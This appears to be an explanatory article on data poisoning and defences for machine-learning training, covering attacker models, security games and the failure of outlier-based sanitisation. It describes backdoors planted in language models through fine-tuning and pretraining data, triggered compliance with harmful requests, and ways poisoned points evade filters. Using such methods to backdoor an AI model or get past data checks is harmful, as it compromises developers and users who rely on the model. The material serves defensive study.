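# Adversarially secure training data: defending learning systems against points from outside the true distribution

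## How training data shapes a learning system, and how it can be poisoned

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning system behaves differently from how its developer intended. The attacker can do this without breaking into anything, because developers collect much of their data from web pages, emails and ratings that strangers produce. The defender must train a useful system even though some of the examples may come from an attacker. A training procedure is adversarially secure if its guarantee holds for every set of examples that an attacker could supply within a stated limit, even if the attacker knows the defence.

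### Examples, losses and gradient steps

In supervised learning, a training example pairs an input x with the answer y that the system should give. For a spam filter, x is a message and y is the label "spam" or "legitimate". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss measures how far the model's output for x is from y, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all the examples small.

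The search proceeds by gradient steps. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the parameters change, and each step moves the parameters a little way down that slope. Suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts w·x and is trained with the squared loss (y − wx)². If w is 1 and the example is x = 2, y = 6, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope, −2x(y − wx), is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8 and the loss on this example falls to 5.76. If the next example is x = 2, y = −20, the slope is +94.4 and the same rule lowers w to −2.92. The rule doesn't depend on who supplied the example. Real networks have billions of parameters and average the slope over many examples at a time, which dilutes a single bad one, but they use the same kind of arithmetic.

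A small loss on the training set is useful only if later inputs resemble the training data. The usual assumption is that both come from the same distribution, meaning a process that produces the same kinds of cases with the same frequencies. The true distribution is the one that honest training data is meant to come from. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that most learning algorithms rely on an assumption like this, and that it generally fails in security settings, where someone has a reason to tamper with the data.

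### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Nobody gives it the right answer for each input.

Suppose a warehouse robot starts each run at the door. Its state is where it stands, and an action is something it can do there. At the door it can pick up the nearest parcel, which ends the run with a reward of 4, or drive on to the back aisle for no immediate reward. In the back aisle it can collect a large parcel for a reward of 10. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as (door, drive on, 0), (back aisle, collect, 10). The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a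 reward by 0.9, driving on has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 4 for picking up the nearest parcel, so the better policy is to drive on.

If an attacker changes the recorded reward in the back aisle from 10 to 2, driving on appears to be worth only 1.8, and training produces a robot that takes the nearest parcel. Altering a record from the back aisle therefore changes what the robot does at the door.

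In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which the developer can at least inspect beforehand. In online learning, the current policy generates the next trajectories. A robot training online that has wrongly learned to avoid the back aisle stops going there, so it records no runs that would correct the mistake unless its training makes it occasionally try actions that seem worse.

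### The stages of a language model, and who supplies the data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train it in stages that use both kinds of learning.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. For each token in a document, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. That following token serves as the label, so whoever wrote the document has in effect labelled the data. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing power.

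Much of that text comes from the open web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with datasets published by third parties. Anthropic's own crawlers collected data from March 2024 to July 2026, according to the corresponding document for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026). A third-party copy of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also lists synthetic data, which has no human author.

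Developers use software to filter web text before training a model on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* mentions filtering for quality, duplicates and safety. Text planted by an attacker must get through crawling, extraction and filtering to affect the model, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much of it does. The same paper notes that the datasets are too large for people to check by reading them.

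Supervised fine-tuning follows. The developer trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, applying the same loss to the response. Human annotators or AI-assisted pipelines produce these pairs, according to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The datasets are small by comparison (the paper's experiments used 24,500 examples), so each example makes up a far larger share of the data than a web page does in pretraining.

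In preference training, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer can train the language model on these comparisons directly, or first train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. The reward model's loss on one comparison is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model already scores the better response one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores with a gradient of size 0.27 with respect to that gap. If an annotator has swapped the two labels, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.73. The false label's gradient is 2.7 times as large as the true label's because the model had already ranked the pair correctly.

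The last stage is reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the policy is the language model, and the reward comes when the response is complete. If the developer uses a reward model, training maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving the policy too far from the fine-tuned model. For mathematics and programming, the developer can instead use a verifier, a fixed program that checks the answer or runs tests on the code. The model writes the responses at this stage, but the prompts, reference answers and tests still come from the developer's staff, contractors or public collections.

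Outsiders may be able to poison the data used in later stages of training as well as in pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats only pretraining as open to outsiders, because anyone can publish a web page while attacks on later stages require access to the developer's pipeline. But NIST observes that instruction tuning and training from human feedback may deliberately gather data from large numbers of people, and Sanderson and colleagues add that developers often get such data from third parties and cannot always verify its integrity. An attacker may therefore be able to get the necessary access by working as an annotator.

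### What a poisoner may want

A poisoned point is a training example that an attacker added or altered to change what the system learns. The attacker may want to damage the system's performance in general, cause one chosen error, or create a backdoor.

General damage makes the system too unreliable to use. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, demonstrated it on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attacker controlled the body of each attack email but not its headers or label, and the filter trained on every attack message as spam. With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, the filter would have been useless to most users after an attack of 101 messages full of ordinary vocabulary.

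The filter's formula helps explain this. Suppose a word occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in 2 of 5,000 spam messages. Its raw spam score is 0.09, on a scale where 1 means pure spam. After the filter trains on 101 more spam messages containing the word, the score is 0.83. A more common word, in 200 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, also starts at 0.09, but 101 more spam messages raise its score only to 0.37. An attacker can change a rare word's score with fewer messages because few of the original training messages contain it.

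The 1 per cent in this result is a share of messages, and the attack messages were long. At 2 per cent of the messages, they already held six to seven times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. The contamination rate, the fraction of the training set that the attacker controls, therefore depends a good deal on whether it is measured in messages or tokens.

An attacker can also make a system fail on one chosen input while it works normally on others. In the same study, the attacker was a company that wanted a customer's email filter to block a rival's bid. A well-informed attacker could keep the target message out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target message still changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the 20 targets.

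A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned points that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. A backdoored spam filter would sort mail correctly except that it would let through any message containing the attacker's pattern. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the system does what the attacker wanted. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 24,500 examples. They poisoned roughly 90 of these, which was 2 per cent of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuned model complied with more than 90 per cent of triggered harmful requests and almost none of the untriggered ones.

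Other sources use different names for these aims. NIST classifies general damage under "availability" and groups chosen errors with backdoors under "integrity", while Nelson and colleagues also count the buried bid as an availability attack because it withholds legitimate mail. Developers can usually detect general damage from ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST says. A chosen error or a backdoor hardly changes those figures, so a poisoned model can pass routine evaluation on clean data, as Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*.

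### Attacks at the time of use

Poisoning changes a system's parameters, whereas many better-known attacks change only the input to the finished system. Examples include images altered slightly to make a classifier err and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) notes that a manipulated input affects the case at hand, while a change in training can affect every later prediction. An operator can block a malicious input when it arrives, but removing the effect of poisoned pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch.

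Two cases are close to the border between poisoning a system's training data and attacking the system in use. A backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, first planting the poisoned points and later presenting the trigger. A malicious web page can be used for prompt injection, if a chatbot retrieves it while answering a question and its instructions hijack the answer, or for poisoning, if a crawler collects it and a developer later trains on it. Hershkovitz also uses "data poisoning" for tampering with retrieval sources. The narrower sense, which covers only training data, fits the defences discussed here because they all act on what a system learns.

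### History

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and the spam-filter work to 2008. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They used 100 examples to train it to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, and let an attacker who knew the data add one point. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, though results varied widely between runs because the training set was so small. Backdoors in image classifiers followed in 2017. Researchers had poisoned language models through instruction tuning by 2023 and through human preference data by 2024, and in 2025 Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining with about 250 documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*,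 from October 2026, examines whether text planted on the web can make an agent carry out a particular action after all its later training. In nearly all of this work, researchers attacked their own models. Hershkovitz considers poisoning a practical threat already, but describes attacks on the training stages of deployed language models as largely theoretical.

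## What it means for a point to come from outside the true distribution

For a spam filter, the true distribution P would be the mail that people normally receive, with every message correctly labeled. A point comes from outside P if some other process produced it. This depends on the point's history and may not be detectable from the point itself, since an attacker can write a message that an honest person might also have written. Researchers therefore usually begin with an attacker model rather than a definition of a bad point. The model describes what an attacker can do to a dataset and how much of it they can affect.

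### Attacker models

The classic model is the one that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964. Each training point comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where ε is the contamination rate and Q is any distribution the attacker likes. In effect, every point is honest with probability 1 − ε and the attacker's with probability ε. As Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) define it in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, the attacker may know P and the training algorithm when choosing Q, but has not seen the data. With 1,000 points and an ε of 1 per cent, the attacker supplies 10 points on average, and more than 15 about one time in twenty.

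Huber's attacker can add points but can't remove any. If a rare kind of message makes up 0.5 per cent of honest mail and ε is 1 per cent, it still makes up at least 0.495 per cent of the mixture, whatever distribution Q the attacker adds. A stronger attacker can replace P with any distribution within ε of it in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This attacker can move the whole 0.5 per cent elsewhere, so that the filter never receives a message of that kind. Every Huber mixture is within ε of P, so the total-variation attacker can also do everything that Huber's can.

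Both of these attackers are oblivious, meaning that they choose how to corrupt the data before it is drawn. An adaptive attacker chooses after seeing the data. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses the strong contamination model throughout, in which the attacker inspects n honest points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. With 1,000 points and an ε of 1 per cent, the attacker can replace at most 10 points, but can choose the 10 that are most useful to the learner. Apart from chance variation in the number of bad points, this attacker is at least as strong as the total-variation one.

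Work on poisoning often measures an attack by counting points. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) lets the attacker add εn points to n clean ones and change nothing else, because anyone can submit a product review but altering a stored one requires a break-in. An ε of 30 per cent means 300 points added to 1,000, or 23 per cent of the combined set. *Abstract Gradient Training*, by Sosnin and colleagues, also covers deleting or replacing up to a fixed number of points. Replacing a point amounts to deleting one and inserting another, so 10 replacements use up a budget of 20 if deletions and insertions count separately.

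Some attackers can alter points only in limited ways. An attacker who flips labels can change y but not x. Under a bounded-change model, the attacker can pick up to k examples and move each input by at most some distance δ, for instance by changing each pixel of an image by no more than δ, and may also be able to change labels. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, treat label flipping as the special case in which δ is zero, and "clean-label" attacks as the case in which labels cannot change. An attacker who can freely replace k points can imitate any of these attacks, so is stronger. But this comparison assumes that both attackers can change the same number of points. A tiny change to all 1,000 images is neither weaker nor stronger than 10 free replacements, and a guarantee against one does not imply a guarantee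 against the other.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, express most of these models in a single form. Each change from one point to another has a weight, and the attacker can make any set of changes whose average weight over the dataset is at most 1. If each replacement has weight 1/ε, which is 100 at a contamination rate of 1 per cent, an attacker facing 1,000 points can replace at most 10. Forbidden changes, such as altering x in the label-flipping model, have infinite weight.

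Blanc and Valiant used this form to ask how much an attacker gains by seeing the data. They start with any algorithm that withstands an oblivious attacker, collect a much larger dataset and run the algorithm on a random part of it. An adaptive attacker sees the large dataset but can't know which points the algorithm will use, and Blanc and Valiant prove that the algorithm does almost as well as it did against the oblivious attacker. They conclude that keeping a dataset private gives little extra robustness. Their bound on the larger dataset grows as the fourth power of the original size, though, so 1,000 points could become a trillion before counting constants. Some increase is necessary for at least one task, deciding whether the average of high-dimensional bell-curve data is zero. Using results from Canonne and colleagues, Blanc and Valiant derive a case where n points suffice against an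 oblivious attacker but about n^(4/3) are necessary against an adaptive one, so 1,000 points would become about 10,000. The adaptive attacker has no such advantage when the task is to estimate the average.

The differences are smaller still for the simpler problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that a defender needs at most a constant factor more data against a total-variation attacker with contamination rate ε than against a Huber attacker with rate 2ε. Letting either attacker see the data is equivalent to raising ε by an arbitrarily small percentage. In this problem, getting the rate wrong by a factor of two matters more than choosing the wrong model from this list.

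### The security game

The security requirement is a game between a defender and an attacker. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes this game, and Steinhardt and colleagues state it compactly for poisoning. The version below adds the defender's commitment as the first move.

1. The defender fixes a training procedure A, and the attacker learns what it is.
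2. Nature draws a clean dataset D from P.
3. The attacker picks a dataset D′ from T(D), the set of all datasets that the attacker model allows.
4. The defender trains on D′ and suffers the loss L(A(D′)) on new points from P.

A is secure up to a loss of b if L(A(D′)) ≤ b for every D′ in T(D). Because the clean data is random, this bound is usually proved to hold only with high probability. L can also measure something other than average error, such as whether the system gets one chosen input wrong or responds to a trigger.

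Security depends on the worst D′, and an experiment with known attacks tries only a few. If ten attacks fail, the defender has learned only that ten members of T(D) are harmless. Steinhardt and colleagues make this point about earlier defences, few of which had faced a determined attacker. They assume the attacker knows both the algorithm and the clean data, following the rule in cryptography that a system shouldn't depend on the secrecy of its design. The defender can still keep some things unpredictable. Blanc and Valiant's method works because the algorithm picks its random subsample after the attacker has acted. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues don't rely on such unpredictability and assume that the attacker knows even the initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

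Random noise does much less damage than an attacker. Suppose that a filter has 1,000 training messages of 100 kinds, ten of each, and classifies each kind by majority vote. If every label independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 50 labels will be wrong, scattered across the kinds. The filter misclassifies a kind only if at least six of its ten labels are wrong, and the chance that this happens to any of the 100 kinds is about 1 in 3,600. An attacker who can choose which 50 labels to flip could flip six in each of eight kinds and make the filter misclassify all eight. For learning problems more generally, Canonne and colleagues describe random label noise as much easier for algorithms to handle than label noise that an attacker chooses.

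Natural distribution shift also differs from poisoning in that nobody chooses the change in response to the training procedure. Spam, for example, changes from month to month, so a filter receives mail unlike its training data. A worst-case guarantee covers some natural departures from P. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that the strong contamination model includes cases where the assumed distribution is slightly wrong, as long as the error is within ε in total variation. But a new camera may make every picture a little brighter, which changes all 1,000 points and exceeds a 1 per cent budget. A learner can be robust to either brighter pictures or poisoning without being robust to the other.

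### Four test points

A spam filter's training set might contain a message from a real lottery telling someone that they have won, correctly labeled as legitimate. Few legitimate messages look like this, so it is an outlier by most measures, but the true distribution P does occasionally produce such messages. It is therefore a true point, and the filter needs it to classify the next winner's mail correctly. Diakonikolas and Kane give an extreme example of how much a rare point can matter, in which one value x has probability ε, no other single value has positive probability, and the average of the distribution is x. A learner with uncorrupted data can find the average by waiting until a value repeats. An attacker who can remove an ε fraction of the data can remove the copies of x, and the remaining data then contains no information about the average. This is why nobody can estimate an average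 robustly without assuming something about P, for example that its rare values can't affect the average so much.

An annotator may also click "spam" by accident on a message from a colleague. This isn't a poisoned point, because no attacker was involved. Whether it comes from outside P depends on how the defender defines P. If P is mail with correct labels, the mistake is outside P and uses up part of the tolerance. If annotators mislabel 0.5 per cent of messages, a procedure that is secure up to ε = 1 per cent can tolerate only another 0.5 per cent from an attacker. The defender could instead define P as mail labelled by these annotators, mistakes included. The procedure can then tolerate the full 1 per cent from an attacker, but the filter is trained to reproduce the annotators' errors.

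It is harder to say whether a true example planted many times comes from outside P. Suppose a harmless message makes up 1 in 10,000 of the messages in P, and an attacker sends 100 copies to a filter that trains on 10,000 honest messages. Each copy is genuine mail with the right label, and P could have produced any one of them, but a sample of this size from P would almost never contain 101. The copies make up 1 per cent of the enlarged dataset instead of 0.01 per cent, and in Huber's formula they correspond to a Q that always returns the same true point. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack of this general kind, in which the attacker sends harmless messages that share their vocabulary with a later spam campaign. The filter correctly learns that these messages are legitimate and then lets the spam through. Checking each label would find no errors, because only the frequency of the examples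 is false. Counting duplicates would help only partly, because honest mail contains newsletters that thousands of people receive.

Finally, an attacker can submit a message about a meeting, of ordinary length and vocabulary, labelled as spam. The label is false, but the message resembles honest mail more closely than the lottery message does. A careless annotator who mislabelled the same message would produce an identical record. Training on either record gives the same filter, and no program that sees only the records can tell which one came from an attacker.

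Larger datasets don't remove this ambiguity. Suppose that 63 per cent of a product's ratings are positive and that an attacker wrote a tenth of them. Perhaps 70 per cent of honest customers liked the product and the attacker's ratings are all negative, which gives 0.9 × 70 = 63. Or perhaps 60 per cent of honest customers liked it and 90 per cent of the attacker's ratings are positive, which gives 54 + 9 = 63. A million more ratings from the same mixture would still fit both explanations. Diakonikolas and Kane use the same argument for bell-curve data to show that an error proportional to ε remains no matter how large the sample is, even against Huber's attacker.

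If the attacker wrote a tenth of those ratings, a defender can still conclude that the honest share lies between 59 and 70 per cent, whichever ratings are planted. Such a guarantee requires a limit on how many points the attacker controls, but nobody has to identify them. In reinforcement learning, what the limit should count is less obvious because the policy helps determine which data exists. Zhu (2024), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, applies ε to whole training episodes, any part of which the attacker may change.

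### Christiano's case for a worst-case standard

In *Handling adversarial errors*, Paul Christiano (2016) gave a reason to want worst-case guarantees even where nobody is attacking. He discusses the mistakes a learner makes by itself while still learning, and doesn't discuss planted data. For some learners, one can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes but can't prove when they will occur. A developer who wants to show that the whole system works must either assume something more about the timing or make the system safe even if the mistakes come at the worst possible moments. Christiano saw no good candidate for the assumption and preferred the second option.

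His example is a system that answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, a person asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the system if the answers are consistent. The person then repeats the check on a randomly chosen half, and continues until the range is a single number, which the person can verify by hand. This works if the system never errs. But if it wrongly treats 1 as prime and is otherwise faultless, its answer about the full range is always wrong, and each check has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1 and exposing the error.

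Christiano concluded that such a failure can indicate that the training data isn't rich enough. The random checks almost never cover the one place where the system needs correction, and a worst-case analysis reveals this gap without anyone guessing where it is. He considered the failure evidence against the scheme, but allowed that some algorithms might fail the worst-case test and still work in practice.

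Part of this carries over to poisoning. In the spam filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked, a rare word's score was easier to move than a common one's because the filter had less honest evidence about it. If a few planted points can reverse a prediction, the developer has probably found a region with little honest data. Adding data is a less reliable remedy for poisoning, though. More honest examples of the rare word would help if the attacker can add only a fixed number of messages. If the attacker's share stays at a tenth however much data arrives, as with the product ratings, more data of the same kind doesn't help. Christiano's learner also eventually stops making mistakes because it receives corrections, whereas a poisoned point stays in the dataset until someone removes it.

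### Whether the standard is too pessimistic

Real attackers seldom know the whole training set, and few can compute the best possible attack on a large network. A defender who assumes an attacker with both abilities may therefore be preparing for someone who doesn't exist. Barreno and colleagues argue that it is better to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one, as is standard practice in computer security. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover what the defender gives up by overestimating.

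Vallinayagam and colleagues showed that, in their two-distribution problem, setting ε slightly wrong in either direction can do serious harm. They constructed distributions over three possible values for which a standard robust test fails if the defender sets ε slightly too low. As the sample grows, the sum of the test's two error rates approaches 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Setting ε slightly too high can increase the amount of data required by much more than a constant factor. These cases were specially chosen, and they also showed that robustness increases the data required by at most a constant factor if ε is small enough compared with the gap between the two distributions.

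The worst case is not always bad. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a classifier protected by a filter that uses the true centre of each class and discards points too far from it. On two image tasks, separating handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4 per cent, even with 30 per cent poison. Their approximate upper limits for any attack were 7 per cent on the digits and 10 per cent on the animals. On film reviews, an attack they carried out with 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, so pessimism was justified there. In practice, however, nobody knows the true centres. When the filter used centres estimated from the poisoned data, an attack with 30 per cent poison raised the error on the digits to 40 per cent.

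Some of the apparent pessimism comes from the methods of proof. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues note that most methods for neural networks compute an upper limit on the damage, which can be so loose that it guarantees nothing even when the system is robust. A developer who gets such a limit therefore can't tell whether the system is vulnerable or the limit is just too loose. Sosnin and colleagues' own method finds the exact worst case, but so far only for small linear models.

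Realistic assumptions are better placed in T(D), the list of things the attacker can do. If trusted staff label every message, the defender can rule out label flips by outsiders, and if nobody outside can reach the stored data, the attacker can only add points. Christiano narrowed his own standard in a similar way a few months later. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), he proposed a model concerned only with catastrophic failures and counted as an advantage that it "avoids being obviously impossible". Assuming that an attacker won't think of something harmful they could do is a different kind of concession, because the defender can't check that assumption before the attack.

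## Why removing outliers does not remove poisoned points

A common defence against poisoning is data sanitisation. The developer gives every training point a score for how unusual it looks, deletes the points with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the intuition behind it, which amounts to this argument:

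1. A point that resembles honest data can't change the model much, so a harmful point has to be unusual.
2. A detector that scores points one at a time can find the unusual ones.
3. Deleting those points therefore protects the model.

The argument is reasonable for one bad point among a thousand, but it fails when an attacker chooses many points together, because their small individual effects can add up.

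### Points that look ordinary one at a time

Suppose each honest point consists of 10,000 measurements, each drawn independently from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 (a Gaussian with identity covariance). A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of its 10,000 squared measurements, which average 1 each, so the distance itself is close to 100. Nearly all honest points are between 98 and 102 units from the mean.

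An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the data puts all of those points at distance 100 in the same direction. About half of the honest points are farther out, but they lie in all directions and the honest points cancel out in the average. The poisoned points add up and move the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is one standard deviation of the honest data in that direction.

Deleting the farthest 5 per cent of points slightly raises the poisoned share of the remaining data, to 1.05 per cent, because the cutoff falls at a distance of about 101 and every deleted point is honest. If the filter measures distance from the mean of the combined data, the poisoned points are at 99, slightly closer to the mean than the honest ones. A detector that searches for points far from their neighbours does no better. It scores the poisoned points as the most normal in the dataset, because they are close together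 while two honest points are typically 141 apart.

A shift of 1 in the estimated centre of a class can make a classifier useless. Suppose two classes of such data have centres 2 apart, and a system assigns each new point to the nearer centre. With accurate centres, it misclassifies 16 per cent of points. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of each class can move each estimated centre a distance of 1 towards the other, so that the two coincide and the system does no better than chance.

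The assumption that harmful points must be unusual is much closer to true when each point has few measurements. With d measurements of unit variance, honest points lie about √d from the mean, and a fraction ε of the data placed at that distance can move the mean by ε√d. With a single measurement, 1 per cent of the data placed this way moves the mean by only 0.01.

The poisoned points are all 100 standard deviations from the mean in the same direction, but the defender doesn't know that direction, and every honest point is also about that far from the mean in its own direction. The difference shows only when the points are examined together, because the poison raises the variance along the shared direction from 1 to about 100. Spectral filters search for directions with unusually high variance, which a detector that scores each point by its distance can't find.

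### A limit on the damage from points that pass the filter

Even a filter that lets poison through restricts where the poison can lie. In 2017 Steinhardt and colleagues used this restriction to calculate an approximate limit on the damage any attacker could do to a two-class classifier. They combined two filters. The sphere filter deletes points too far from the centre of their labelled class. The slab filter projects each point onto the line through the two class centres, and deletes the point if its projection is too far from the centre of its labelled class.

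The limit follows from three observations. With enough data, the average loss on new points is close to the average loss on the clean training points. Adding the loss on the poisoned points can only increase this figure, because losses are never negative. And the defender trains by minimising the combined loss, so any other parameters θ would give a combined loss at least as high. The damage is therefore at most

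(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter)

for whatever θ one cares to try. Suppose that some θ has an average clean loss of 0.03, and that no point inside the filter has a loss above 0.2. With 30 per cent poison, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified point, so a loss of 0.09 means that the classifier gets at most about 9 per cent of new points wrong.

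Their algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit. At each step it finds the permitted point with the largest loss and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The points found along the way also form an attack, which shows how much of the calculated damage an attacker could do. On their two image tasks, digits and dogs versus fish, the attack's training loss nearly matched the limit. On text it fell well short of the limit, though the attack on film reviews was still serious. Each review has 89,527 word counts, compared with 784 pixels for a digit, and most of the words are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. The irrelevant words give an attacker more room to place points that pass the filter, without moving the two classes any farther apart.

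The calculation assumes that the classifier performs about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that the honest points the filter deletes don't matter. The second assumption can fail for rare but useful points such as the genuine lottery message. The loss must also be convex, so that training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. This requirement rules out neural networks. Finally, the calculation requires the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore presented it as a tool for comparing defences during design, not as a guarantee of a deployed system's performance.

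The low limits for the image tasks also depended on a fixed filter, whose rule doesn't change with the submitted data. Steinhardt and colleagues based theirs on the true class centres, but a defender could build a fixed filter from a list of permitted words. A data-dependent filter estimates the centres from the combined data, so an attacker can change the filter as well as the model. With 30 per cent poison, such an attack raised the error on dogs and fish from 1 to 22 per cent. The poison moved an estimated centre, which rotated the line between the centres and let in points that the original slab filter would have deleted. With 5 per cent poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks.

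### Attacks designed to pass the filters

A year later the same three researchers, Koh and colleagues, tested attacks against five data-dependent filters. The attacker could add only 3 per cent poison. Two of the filters were versions of the sphere and slab filters. The others deleted points that had a high loss under a model trained on all the data, points outside the main directions of variation, and points far from their five nearest neighbours. Each filter removed 5 per cent of each class, more than the attacker had added. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, but had to raise the error whichever filter the defender chose.

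| Task | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison, after the most effective filter |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or legitimate) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs or fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s or 7s | 0.7% | Little change |

The nearest-neighbour filter and the filter based on directions of variation contributed almost nothing, because the poisoned points lay close together. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear classifiers and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, an attacker can group points this way without weakening the attack. The high-loss filter has a related weakness, because it scores points with a model that has already trained on them. If that model has learned to fit the poisoned points, their loss is low, and honest points may have the higher loss instead.

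Stronger regularisation, meaning a larger penalty on large parameters, often increased the damage from poisoning in these experiments, even though regularisation reduces the effect of any single point. The model became less able to fit the poisoned and honest points at the same time, and made more errors on honest data.

When the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or a less exact training procedure, the high-loss filter significantly reduced the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other four defenses. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical message, so a person reading them might have noticed the poisoning, but Koh and colleagues deliberately studied datasets too large for anyone to read.

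### Triggers and natural features

It is hard even to say what a backdoor detector should search for. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions, and gives two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In one example, researchers added hats to some photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to label a photograph "cat" if it contained a hat. An honest collection could also happen to contain many cats in hats, and it would produce much the same classifier. In the other example, they didn't change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can still trigger an ordinary ImageNet classifier to label it "tennis ball", whatever else the photograph shows.

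A detector needs some basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls. Khaddaj and colleagues found that existing defences rely on one of four assumptions to make this distinction, each of which can be false.

| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows about the defence chooses examples that don't separate |
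| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels and do help |
| Features found in more examples than the attacker controls are enough for good accuracy | Good accuracy depends on rare features |

They instead proposed assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the model's score on examples with that feature rises when one more such example is added to the training set. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, since adding a picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while a patch of sky is a weak one. They justified this assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

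They tested a detector based on this idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with eight backdoor attacks that poisoned 1.5 to 10 per cent of the data. To estimate the strengths, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets for each attack. Without a defence, the classifiers correctly labelled 11 to 76 per cent of images containing the trigger. After the detector deleted the most suspicious tenth of the data (a fifth in one case), they labelled 83 to 85 per cent correctly. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Spectral Signatures, a defence that removes outliers from the network's internal representation, left accuracy on triggered images at 31 per cent or less in three of the eight cases.

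The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data failed at first for one of the attacks with 5 per cent poison. A random half of the data already contained so many triggered images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The detector worked once the researchers used smaller subsets. A more general problem is that a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. If that feature is a rare dog breed, the procedure will delete pictures of that breed.

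Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples and by observing that nobody has formally described how photographs are distributed, but they don't prove that detection is impossible. Their argument also covers only what a defender can learn from the data itself. A defender who knows that all the cats in hats came from one new contributor has additional evidence.

### Text that transmits an unrelated trait

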